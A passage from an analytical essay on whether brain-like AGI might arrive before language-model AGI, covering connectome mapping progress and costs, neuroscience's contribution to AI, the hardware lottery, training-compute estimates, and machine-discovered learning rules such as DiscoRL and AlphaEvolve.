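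This objection is sound about whether a new method would replace language models. A method that was better than them at a single task would probably become a part of them, as state-space models did. The objection is weaker about how long a new method will take to appear, because a strong incumbent doesn't stop a small group from having an idea. Stockfish was the strongest incumbent in the table, far better than any human, and it had improved for years under constant testing. AlphaZero still beat it at the first attempt, although that took the resources of one of the world's richest companies.

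Alexander expects new paradigms to arrive late for a different reason. He says that in the past they have caught on when an old method stopped improving with scale. Language models are still improving with scale, so he doesn't expect the leading laboratories to risk much on anything else. If scaling stopped working, he thinks there would be a few months of confusion while the laboratories tried existing proposals, after which progress would resume where it left off.

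The history supports him in part. The best image recognition programs with hand-designed features got no better between 2011 and 2012, just before researchers abandoned them. But recurrent translation models were still improving quickly when the transformer beat them, and so was Stockfish when AlphaZero beat it. Both new methods came from large laboratories that had no pressing need for them. A laboratory might find a better method while language models are still improving, just because it employs many curious people.

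In predicting a few months of confusion, he also assumes that someone has already developed the right proposal. That was true in image recognition, because a small group had kept working on neural networks for decades while most of the field ignored them. If the brain-like algorithm is still unknown when scaling stops, there would be no existing proposal to fund, and the delay would depend on how long someone took to discover it.

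## Whether brain science sets the pace

Neuroscience is the obvious place to look for the missing algorithm, because human brains already run it. If neuroscientists are the only people who can find it, the arrival of brain-like AGI depends on how fast they work. But they could supply three different things, and building brain-like AGI may not require all of them.

A wiring map, or connectome, lists the neurons in a piece of brain and the synapses through which they signal to one another. A theory of a circuit explains what the circuit computes, for example that certain cells signal the difference between what an animal expected and what happened. A learning rule describes how connections change with experience, precisely enough for a programmer to implement it and get a system that has learned something difficult.

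### What a builder needs

Someone building brain-like AGI needs the learning rule, a network for it to run in, and a source of reward. The weights of a language model are a complete wiring map, with exact connection strengths that no connectome has. An engineer who had only the weights could run the model but would struggle to work out how to train another, while someone who knew the training procedure could start from random weights without seeing a finished model. Byrnes makes a similar distinction in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*. He thinks that understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI is far easier than understanding it completely, and compares the easier task to knowing how to train an image-recognition network.

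Neuroscientists have some learning rules already. In the late 1990s they found that many synapses strengthen when the sending neuron fires up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaken when the order is reversed. If Δ*t* is the delay from the sending neuron's pulse to the receiving neuron's, the change in strength is roughly

Δ*w* = *A* e^(−Δ*t*/τ) when Δ*t* is positive, and −*B* e^(Δ*t*/τ) when it is negative

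where *A*, *B* and τ are constants that experimenters measure. This takes a few lines of code, but it depends only on the two neurons that the synapse joins, so unlike backpropagation it gives no indication of whether the change is an improvement. Nobody has used timing rules alone to train a large network as well as gradient descent does.

A map is essential for whole-brain emulation, which copies a particular brain neuron by neuron. A faithful copy of a human brain would be generally intelligent even if nobody understood why. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists what emulation would also need: recordings of what the neurons do, details of their chemistry and the way connections change over time. If emulation were the only way to build a brain-like system, the speed of mapping would matter a great deal.

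### How far the maps have got

To make a connectome, researchers preserve a brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, a stage called proofreading.

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium described a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, containing some 120,000 neurons and 523 million software-detected synapses. The consortium had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same mouse while it was alive, so it could compare that activity with the wiring. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected errors in the mapped output fibres of just over 1,700 neurons, between 1 and 2% of the total.

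| Animal | Neurons | State of the map in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps, the earliest from 1986 |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete and proofread |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, partly proofread |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, 104 neurons proofread |

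The next step in mice is to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain. The US National Institutes of Health began a $150 million mapping programme in 2023 that included two projects of this size. One, led by Harvard, covers part of the hippocampus. It seems to have lost government support in 2025, though Zanichelli and colleagues say the technical work is apparently continuing. The other, led by the Allen Institute, covers parts of the loop that joins the cortex to the striatum and thalamus. It plans to use two microscopes for five years. Imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50.

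Estimates of the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain range from about $100 million to more than $20 billion. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* (2023) set out a plan for such a map. Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 emulation report, says in *Building Brains on a Computer* that Wellcome estimated $200–300 million for imaging, another $7–21 billion for proofreading and up to 17 years for the whole job. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping tools, also attributes more than 95% of the cost to proofreading. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million would be enough, because of three advances. Researchers can swell brain tissue to 20 times its size and image it with ordinary light, E11's protein labels give neurons distinct colours, and a Google program called PATHFINDER does much of the proofreading.

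The two estimates differ mainly in the cost per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at about $16,500 for the first worm map and roughly $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, the bottom of Wellcome's range for proofreading. The summary of the emulation report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, or $70 million for the mouse. But the cost has halved about every five years since 1986, and reaching $1 by 2030 would require halving it about every nine months. Schons's technical reasons for expecting costs to fall faster than the trend may be good, but nobody has yet combined the methods on a whole mammalian brain.

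Even at $1 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $86 billion. Schons expects the first human brain emulation within the next few decades, not the next few years. According to the summary, researchers could emulate animals with under a million neurons within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most, but an emulated insect wouldn't do intellectual work. If brain-like AGI required emulating a human brain, language models would have decades to reach AGI first.

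### What the maps have yielded

The worm's map is nearly 40 years old, and there is still no complete working model of the worm. Schons blames this more on a shortage of recordings than on the map. The best recordings cover about half the worm's neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it crawls freely, because it twists and swings its head so quickly.

Fly researchers have done better. In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a computer model from the map of the whole fly brain. They fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons and calculated how the activity spread, using the strength and sign of each connection. The activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well for feeding and grooming. But Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was silent, and the model couldn't fly, court a mate or learn.

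A study of fly vision shows more clearly what a map can contribute. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 64 types of neuron in the circuits that process motion. Their map showed which cells connect and with how many synapses, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how quickly each cell responds. They assumed that cells of the same type share these properties, which left 734 unknown numbers for about 45,000 neurons. They guessed that the circuit's job was to detect movement, and used gradient descent to find values that let the network judge motion in video clips. Although the networks were trained without recordings from flies, they agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies and correctly predicted which two cell types real flies use to detect the direction of movement.

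This is strong evidence that a map helps to explain what a circuit computes. But the researchers supplied the guess about the circuit's purpose, and guessing is much easier for motion detection than for a patch of human cortex that takes part in reasoning. They also trained the network by gradient descent, while the fly's circuit is largely the product of its genes, so the result is of little help in understanding how a brain learns. Zanichelli and colleagues consider inferring function from structure an unsolved problem in general. They also describe a 2025 model of mouse visual cortex that uses no wiring map. This neural network was trained on recordings from eight mice and could predict how their neurons would respond to new videos. Like the fly model, it predicts neural activity but doesn't explain how brains learn.

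*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, tested neuroscience's methods on a system that people already understood: the 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They had a perfect wiring map and could record all 3,510 transistors. They treated the games as the chip's behaviours and analysed it as neuroscientists analyse brains.

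In one test they removed each transistor in turn, much as researchers study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. Those transistors carry out basic operations that one game happens to need and the others don't, so it would be wrong to call them, for example, *Donkey Kong* transistors. Other analyses found real patterns, including the chip's clock signal, but didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

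A chip is an imperfect stand-in for a brain. It doesn't learn, and it can fail when a single transistor is lost, whereas a brain usually survives the loss of a single cell. The test is still evidence against expecting a theory to emerge once there are enough data, because Jonas and Kording had all the data they could want. It is weaker evidence against starting with a hypothesis. An engineer who suspected that the chip contained a circuit for adding numbers could have looked for one in the map and found it. Lappalainen and colleagues succeeded in much the same way.

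### Which way the ideas have travelled

Convolutional networks, the kind that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, are the usual example of AI borrowing from the brain. From 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at a particular angle and place, while others responded to the same edge anywhere within a small region. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers modelled on these two kinds of cell. Yann LeCun's digit-reading network of 1989 had a similar design.

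Neuroscience supplied only part of this. LeCun's learning rule was backpropagation, which didn't come from studying neurons. His network also used the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, whereas synapses in different parts of the cortex can't share a strength. About 50 years passed between the cat recordings and the contest, most of them after the main idea had reached computer science. As the previous section described, data and hardware caused much of that delay, so faster brain research would probably not have shortened it much.

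Temporal difference learning went the other way. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from surprise. For a single cue, the change in what the animal expects is

Δ*V* = α(*r* − *V*)

where *r* is the reward, *V* is what the animal expected and α is the speed of learning. The rule treats each trial as one event, so it can't explain learning during the seconds between a light and the juice that follows. Sutton and Andrew Barto were working on computer models of animal learning, and they dealt with this by adding the expectation at the next moment. Sutton published the general method in 1988. In the mid-1990s, theorists who knew his equation recognised it in Schultz's recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys.

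A later AI method also came before evidence that the brain does something similar. In 2017 DeepMind researchers improved a game-playing program by having it learn the whole range of rewards an action might bring, not just the average. Three years later, DeepMind and Harvard researchers reported that dopamine neurons in mice fit this method, since some needed a much larger reward than others before their firing rose.

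In both dopamine cases, people working on algorithms came up with the method first, which gave neuroscientists a reason to look for it in the brain. Sutton and Barto did start from experiments on animal conditioning, but nobody worked out the equation by examining neurons. If the same happens with the cortex's algorithm, a machine-learning group could build a brain-like system before neuroscientists recognise its algorithm in the cortex. So slow progress in neuroscience doesn't show that brain-like AGI is far off.

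### The argument from the genome

Byrnes's point that the brain's design must fit in the genome is part of his larger argument in *Foom & Doom 1* that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He adds that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees.

Part of this argument is very strong, because the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, so it holds about 6.2 billion bits, a little under 800 megabytes. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons and, by one estimate that Zanichelli and colleagues cite, 164 trillion synapses. Picking out one neuron from 16 billion takes about 34 bits, so a list of the target of every synapse would need about 700 terabytes, nearly a million times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing the wiring and adjusting it.

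But this doesn't make the rules simple. At 40 characters a line, 800 megabytes is about 20 million lines of code. Most of the genome probably does nothing useful, and much of the rest builds livers and bones, but even a tenth of the genome would be 2 million lines. Byrnes expects something much shorter because the cortex is nearly uniform. It uses the same basic layered structure almost everywhere, including for vision, language and planning. In people who are blind from birth, areas that normally process sight take part in reading Braille. This is good evidence that one procedure can learn many things, though that procedure might still have many parts.

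One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that some of the algorithm may not be in the genes, because other machinery in the body constructs it as the brain develops. A gene lists the building blocks of a protein, and physics determines how the protein folds and what it does in a cell, so a short genome could produce a mechanism that takes a very long program to describe. But someone building brain-like AGI only has to reproduce the mechanism's contribution to learning. A channel in a neuron's membrane has thousands of atoms, yet it might contribute only a delay of a few milliseconds. Nobody knows how much of the brain's biology can be simplified this way, and Zanichelli and colleagues call the question of which details matter central and unresolved.

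Some of the details do look important. Galois's *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"* points to evidence that a single human neuron can compute "one or the other but not both". A standard artificial neuron can't. It fires when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ exceeds a threshold θ, where each input *x* is 0 or 1. It must stay silent with no input, so θ can't be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so both weights must exceed θ. But then their sum exceeds θ too, and the neuron also fires when both inputs are on. Two or three artificial neurons together can do the job, though, so this weakens Byrnes's case less than it might seem. If real neurons can compute more, a builder needs more artificial ones, but not necessarily a different method.

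### Decades without a theory of the cortex

Theories of the cortex disagree about what each layer does. In many versions of predictive coding, a popular theory, deep layers send predictions and upper layers signal errors in them. In Jeff Hawkins's Thousand Brains theory, each small column of cortex learns complete models of objects, and its upper layers hold an estimate of which object it is sensing and compare that estimate with those of neighbouring columns. A cell in an upper layer would therefore fire because something was unexpected in those versions of predictive coding, but because the column had identified an object in Hawkins's theory.

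Recordings of brain activity often fit several theories, so they often can't settle which one is right. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this problem in the Blue Brain Project, which spent years simulating rat cortex and reached 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The simulated activity resembled recordings from real animals, but different settings of the neurons and synapses could have produced similar activity, so the match didn't show that the model worked the way real cortex does. The project also inferred most of the model's wiring from the shapes of neurons, because no map of the connections existed.

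Galois places the gap in neuroscientists' knowledge between the scale of single neurons and the scale of brain regions. They know a great deal about single neurons and know which regions are active during which tasks, but they have few accounts of how a circuit of thousands of cells carries out a step of reasoning. Many of the best methods work only in animals, which can't be asked about language or abstract thought.

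Byrnes responds to the decades of failure by arguing that a simple idea can take a long time to find. Among other examples, he cites causal inference, where he says experts were confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked out an elegant framework. This shows that long failure is compatible with a simple answer, but it is equally compatible with a complicated one. O'Reilly's June 2026 proposal may turn out to be the answer, though earlier theories also had confident and well-informed supporters. The best test of a theory is still the one Byrnes proposes, whether it yields software that can do what the cortex does.

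### Whether existing papers would fill in the details

Byrnes expects the remaining work to go quickly once somebody understands the brain's general method in outline. He describes a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers on how the brain works, and thinks people with that understanding could look up whatever trick they were missing. For example, if an early system learned well but kept overwriting old skills, its builders could look at what the brain does during sleep, or at which chemicals make a synapse harder to change, and they would understand for the first time how to use such findings.

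One commenter, in a long reply under the post, calls this possible but unlikely. He points out that modern language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet took many years of research to reach their present state. The brain looks more complicated to him than that. Byrnes answered a version of this point in a note he added in July 2026. He argues that the story of a long series of improvements to language models is partly misleading. To the extent it is true, he thinks it reflects their dependence on huge amounts of data and computation, which a brain-like system wouldn't share.

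Dopamine research is the closest thing to a test of Byrnes's claim, and it supports both sides. Neuroscientists found their recordings hard to interpret until theorists connected them to Sutton's equation. The same results then made sense and suggested new experiments, as Byrnes predicts for the cortex. But nearly 30 years and thousands of papers later, neuroscientists still haven't filled in the details, as Dudhabhate and Costa's exceptions show.

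Byrnes could fairly reply that a builder doesn't need to settle neuroscientists' disagreements. Engineers had a working version of temporal difference learning before anybody had connected it to dopamine, and they improved it by testing programs instead of waiting for neuroscientists to agree. Someone with a rough but working model of the cortex could do the same, trying each trick from the literature and keeping those that helped. This would be fast if the system took little compute to train and the model was nearly right. If the model was wrong in some important way, the builder would have thousands of tricks to try and no way to tell which of them mattered.

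The date therefore depends mostly on when somebody finds the outline. Byrnes usually says the next paradigm will probably take 5 to 25 years. He doubts it will take less than five, partly because of his impression of how far researchers have got, and he doesn't rule out more than 25.

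## Whether chips, money and software hold back a rival method

Anyone who works out how the cortex learns will have to test the idea on chips and software that engineers have spent more than a decade adapting to other methods. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) says an idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

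Hooker's main example is the neural network. By 1989 researchers had most of the parts of modern deep learning, but the field didn't take it seriously for another two decades or so. She blames this largely on the processors of the time, which handled instructions one after another and couldn't fetch numbers from memory fast enough for the enormous number of multiplications neural networks need. Graphics chips (GPUs), designed for video games, could do thousands of multiplications at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same job with two cores and four GPUs.

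Programming languages mattered too. Until the mid-1990s AI researchers mostly used LISP and Prolog, which suited programs made of logical rules but were awkward for writing neural networks.

### Why a GPU may suit a brain-like method badly

A layer of a standard transformer multiplies the numbers for each token by the same large matrix of weights. The GPU can load a block of that matrix once and use it on hundreds of tokens before loading the next, so its arithmetic units stay busy.

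A neuron in the brain fires only occasionally, and its pulse reaches only the neurons it connects to. Suppose a circuit has 10,000 neurons, each connects to 1% of the others, and 1% of them fire at a given moment. Then 100 neurons each send a pulse to about 100 others, which takes about 10,000 additions. If the same circuit is written as a matrix multiplication, a GPU does 100 million multiplications, and all but about 10,000 of them involve a zero.

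The engineer could program the GPU to skip the zeros, but memory then becomes the limit, because the GPU has to fetch weights from scattered places and uses each only once. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, can do about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second on dense matrices but can read only about 10¹² bytes a second from its main memory. If every pulse through a synapse requires reading one byte, the card can handle at most 10¹² pulses a second, roughly 1% of its advertised speed. A reply under Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* also objects that GPU speeds hold only for dense matrix multiplication.

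Current chips process sparse signals slowly, but this matters only if the brain's method depends on them. The brain-like AGI Byrnes describes would use the brain's learning procedure, and somebody might find a version of that procedure that uses dense matrices. If nobody does, researchers will have to test the method on chips running at a small fraction of their usual speed.

### What happened to capsule networks

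Capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton championed but which never replaced standard image-recognition methods, are the best-documented modern case of a rival method that fits existing AI chips poorly. *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) reports that capsule operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips.

Software was as much the cause as the chips were. Programs for these chips rely on a small set of operations that experts have tuned by hand. A researcher who needs a different one must write it or use a tool that generates the code. Facebook (2018) released such a tool and said that the work otherwise took days or weeks and could intimidate researchers. Barham and Isard found that code from these tools often ran far below the chip's best speed. For a convolution, the standard operation in image recognition,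 the generated code was still eight times too slow after an hour of searching. One tool did beat a hand-tuned version of a single operation after about 17 minutes, but a whole network may need many operations. The easiest way to run capsules was to build them from standard operations, but this made the chip copy and rearrange about a hundred times more data than the calculation required.

A new method that needed a third of the arithmetic but did it at an eighth of the speed would take 2.7 times as long as the old one, and most people would conclude that it was worse.

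Capsules also made more mistakes than the best standard networks on small colour photographs, so slow code can't be the whole reason they failed. Faster experiments might have helped researchers fix those mistakes, but Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. Capsules show that unusual ideas are harder to explore. Neural networks are better evidence that unsuitable hardware can hold back a superior method, because they eventually outperformed their rivals once researchers could train them on GPUs.

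### The money behind the incumbent

The four US companies that spend most on data centres have committed far more money since then. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which collects the companies' own forecasts, reports that at the end of October Amazon expected to invest about $220 billion in 2026, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Together that is $720–740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. Bloomberg's *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports that investors are losing patience. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day.

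Not all of this money goes to language models. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company invested in the third quarter. Much of what the companies are building would also be useful for other methods. Google said that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between 7 and 40. A building with a power supply can house any kind of chip, and the companies will have to replace most of today's chips by the early 2030s.

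Engineers will probably design replacement chips for whatever is earning money at the time. Hooker says that a new chip pays for itself only if people use it for more than three years, and that developing one typically took two to three years and $30–80 million. A rival method that needed its own chip to show commercial promise would have to show that promise before anyone built the chip. The trillion-weight agent that Sutton and Javed hope to run on 20 watts faces this problem. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines it repeatedly, could suffer because developers are optimising chips for transformers.

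But today's GPUs favour any method that relies on dense matrix multiplication, not just transformers. State-space models run on the same chips, which is partly why developers could add them to language models so quickly. The hardware lottery is a serious handicap for a method that differs from transformers as much as the brain seems to, but only a mild one for LeCun's video-trained planners.

### Fewer people and no revenue

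Language models bring in revenue that pays for more researchers, who improve the models. A rival method has no such revenue at first, so its inventors may have to rely on grants or speculative investment. Reviewers will also compare their first attempt with systems that thousands of engineers have tuned for nine years, and students can see that language models are more likely to lead to a job.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years, because leading laboratories stopped publishing their research and language models drew attention away from everything else.

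His figure is a guess, and the effect is hard to measure because the boom also brought many more people into AI. A smaller share of a much larger field could still mean more people working on alternatives than in 2012. Byrnes, who hopes the search for a brain-like method fails, thinks it depends more on people than on machines. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says the arrival of AGI is limited by how fast researchers who work with toy models and publish their findings make progress. Toy models run on cheap hardware, so on his view the incumbents' hold on talent could matter, while their data centres hardly do.

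### Byrnes's one-GPU estimate

Byrnes dismisses the data centres because he guesses that one consumer gaming GPU would be enough to train human-level AGI from scratch and run it at human speed. He argues for this in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*.

The first concerns speed. Byrnes estimates that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ pulses pass through the brain's synapses each second. He treats 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second as a very conservative upper limit on what AGI would need, close to the RTX 4090's 8.3 × 10¹³. The objection about sparse signals matters here because, if the method really did have to handle 10¹⁴ scattered pulses a second, a card that managed 10¹² would be a hundred times too slow.

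The second concerns memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, the memory of more than 4,000 such cards. Byrnes argues that what a person has learned comes to no more than about 100 billion bits once redundancy is removed, which is 12.5 gigabytes, about half of the card's 24. But a system may need more memory while it is learning than a compressed record of what it has learned would take up, and its builders would have to know how to do the compression.

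Even if both parts are right, matching the brain's speed isn't enough to train a system quickly, because a person takes decades to grow up. Byrnes assumes that an artificial learner would be at least 100 times faster overall, because it could run faster, learn from many experiences in parallel and avoid wasting time the way people do. He says training on a single card might take many months, but he expects researchers to use about ten H100s.

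### What a lifetime of computation costs

A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* estimated the price of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A brain doing the equivalent of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would perform that many in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The commenter put the cost at roughly $200,000 in 2025 and expected it to fall to about $30,000 in five years. By this estimate, a dollar bought about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025, and the price would fall by about a third every year.

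The table below converts other estimates to costs at the same prices. The first row uses Byrnes's statement that the next kind of AI will need a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. His example of those models is GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column assumes that each H100 does 10¹⁵ operations a second without interruption.

| Estimate | FLOP | Cost in 2025 | Cost in 2030 | Time on ten H100s |
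|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²² | $13,000 | $2,000 | 23 days |
| One human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | $200,000 | $30,000 | About 1 year |
| Lifetime estimate 100 times too low | 3 × 10²⁵ | $20 million | $3 million | About 95 years |

If the lifetime estimate is right, a university department could pay for a training run, and a company with $20 million could pay for 100 of them. If the estimate is 100 times too low, a run would need 1.5 times as much computation as GPT-4 did, and $20 million would pay for only one. A well-funded start-up could still afford that, especially by 2030, but the obstacle would be much bigger than the price of a single run suggests, because inventors seldom get a new method right the first time and a group that can afford one full attempt learns far less than a group that can afford 100.

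Sparse signals could raise the cost just as much, even if the brain estimate is right. The prices are based on chips running at their full dense speed, so a method that ran at 1% of that speed would cost 100 times as much. If both problems applied, a run would cost $2 billion at 2025 prices, and only a handful of companies could consider it.

The prices themselves may also be optimistic, because chip rents rose in 2026, although newer chips may offer more computation for the money.

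Another reader asked why anyone should count only the computation in one lifetime, when evolution used vastly more to produce the brain that does the learning. The commenter gave the larger figure some weight, but less, because evolution seems so inefficient. Byrnes also argues that the genome is too small to pass on much of what a brain learns. Still, researchers might have to try many learning rules before finding a good one, and the lifetime figure counts only the final, successful run.

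### Whether the data centres would switch

Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten holds even if Byrnes is wrong about the cost. He argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, which the industry has now done. If somebody invents a new method in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly provide enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain. Even a $20 million training run would cost about as much as the four companies now invest in 15 minutes.

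The reply assumes that the new method runs reasonably well on the chips in those data centres, and that a laboratory is willing to use them for it. Alexander doubts that a laboratory would be willing while language models keep improving. Chips are also scarce at the moment, so a team inside a laboratory would have to persuade its managers to take them away from products that make money. If language models stalled, the chips would be easier to get, but the rival method would then face little competition.

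The commenter who worked out the lifetime cost suggests that early versions of a brain-like method might be 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, so a run would cost about $200 million at 2025 prices. At that price, the companies that now make language models would probably be the first to build brain-like AGI, and their data centres would speed up the work once they decided to build it.

Byrnes expects a brain-like method to do nothing impressive until it is almost complete. This causes little trouble if a full attempt costs $13,000, because the inventors can pay for it themselves. If an attempt costs $200 million, they have to ask for the money before they have anything to show, and the incumbents' dominance could then delay a rival for years.

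## Whether language-model systems could discover a more brain-like successor

The companies that might keep chips and researchers away from a rival method also run huge numbers of language-model agents, many of which already do AI research. Language models might discover the method that reaches AGI even if they never reach it themselves.

### Who would have won

For this to happen, language-model systems would have to stop short of AGI, but one of them would have to supply the main idea for a new learning algorithm, not just run experiments that people designed. A system trained with that algorithm would then have to become the first AGI.

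Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and said that AI could not yet do this. Discovering a brain-like successor could involve less autonomy, since people might still do much of the work, but the successor would have to use a different method from language models.

If language-model agents invented a brain-like AGI, the brain-like camp would claim to have been right because the first AGI would learn as a brain does, while the language-model camp would say that its systems had built it. If the agents had no human help, the language-model camp could also argue that they were already AGI, because inventing the algorithm and training the successor would mean they had worked out how to do the full range of human intellectual work. Byrnes could answer that evolution is not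 considered a general intelligence, even though it produced human intelligence.

More likely, people and agents would share the work. How much credit language models deserved would then depend on how much later people would have found the algorithm without them, which nobody could test. For forecasting, it seems most sensible to classify the first AGI by how it learns, so this case would count as brain-like AGI coming first. But better language models would then bring brain-like AGI closer, so the two routes aren't independent.

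### A learning rule found by machine

A researcher, human or artificial, can look for a learning algorithm by testing an idea on a small problem, thinking about the result and trying again. In blind search, a program varies a rule automatically and keeps whatever scores better, with no account of why it works. Byrnes points out that research produced every large-scale learning algorithm so far, from the earliest neural networks to the transformer, while blind search has only set a few details. He expects this to continue. A commenter replied that evolution found the brain's algorithm by brute force, so another search might too.

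The best example of a machine finding a learning rule is DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind described in *Nature*. A reinforcement learning algorithm usually contains a human-written formula for the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The formula combines the agent's rewards with its predictions. Oh and colleagues replaced it with a neural network, the meta-network, which started with random weights and therefore a random learning rule. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learned by this rule. The program then estimated how well they were doing, calculated which small change to the meta-network would have improved their performance, made that change and repeated the process.

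A toy case shows how a program can calculate an improvement to a learning rule. Suppose an agent has a single weight, which starts at 0 and would work best at 10. The rule moves the weight by η times a feedback signal of 2. The weight moves to 2 if η is 1 and to 2.2 if η is 1.1. Since 2.2 is closer to 10, the program raises η, which improves the rule even though nobody has specified what the rule should be. DiscoRL's program does this for all the weights in the meta-network at once.

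Oh and colleagues first ran the search on the standard set of 57 Atari games. The rule it found also worked, unchanged, in two groups of environments the search had not used. A second search added those environments, and the researchers tested the resulting rule on games such as NetHack, where the player explores a dungeon. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that the rules improved as the search used more numerous and varied environments.

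*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a machine could discover alternatives to basic concepts such as value functions. In the 2025 work, each agent made some predictions to which the researchers assigned no meaning. During the search, these predictions came to carry information about large upcoming rewards and about how undecided the agent would soon be between actions. This is modest evidence that a search can discover a useful concept.

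But the researchers chose what the search could vary. It could change the loss, but the agents were still neural networks that learned by gradient descent on that loss. If the cortex uses something other than backpropagation, DiscoRL could not have found its method. People would have to widen the search first, which would require some idea of what they were looking for. DiscoRL also didn't involve a language model, though a language-model agent could presumably set up a similar search.

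### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's system of the same name, a coding agent that uses language models to discover algorithms. The user gives it a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator, code that scores any proposed solution. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, the system keeps a population of programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle continues from the best.

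This falls somewhere between research and blind search. A language model trained on most published code suggests changes that are much better than random ones, but the system chooses which to keep only by their score.

Alexander Novikov, a DeepMind researcher, told VentureBeat that AlphaEvolve had made one vital piece of code 23% faster, which saved 1% of the computation needed to train Google's Gemini models. AlphaEvolve also designed a procedure that found new ways to multiply matrices, one of which beat a record that had stood for 56 years. These are real discoveries, and the 1% saving is a small example of AI speeding up its own development, but multiplying matrices faster does not change the learning algorithm.

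People also did more of the work than the description suggests. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months adjusting their problem statements because they kept discovering constraints they had forgotten and scores that led the system towards invalid solutions. Deciding what to measure was a large part of the research that AlphaEvolve couldn't do.

It isn't clear which kind of search is best for finding learning rules. Some researchers evolve rules as neural networks, and others have a language model propose rules as code. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to compare such methods in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* because few researchers had done so.

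### How much AI research machines now do

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. But people had intervened in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

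Anthropic published its own index that month, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from 0, for work with no AI involvement, to 5, for work AI does without a human in the loop. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached level 4 by August, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that AI had at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and that none of the work was at level 5.

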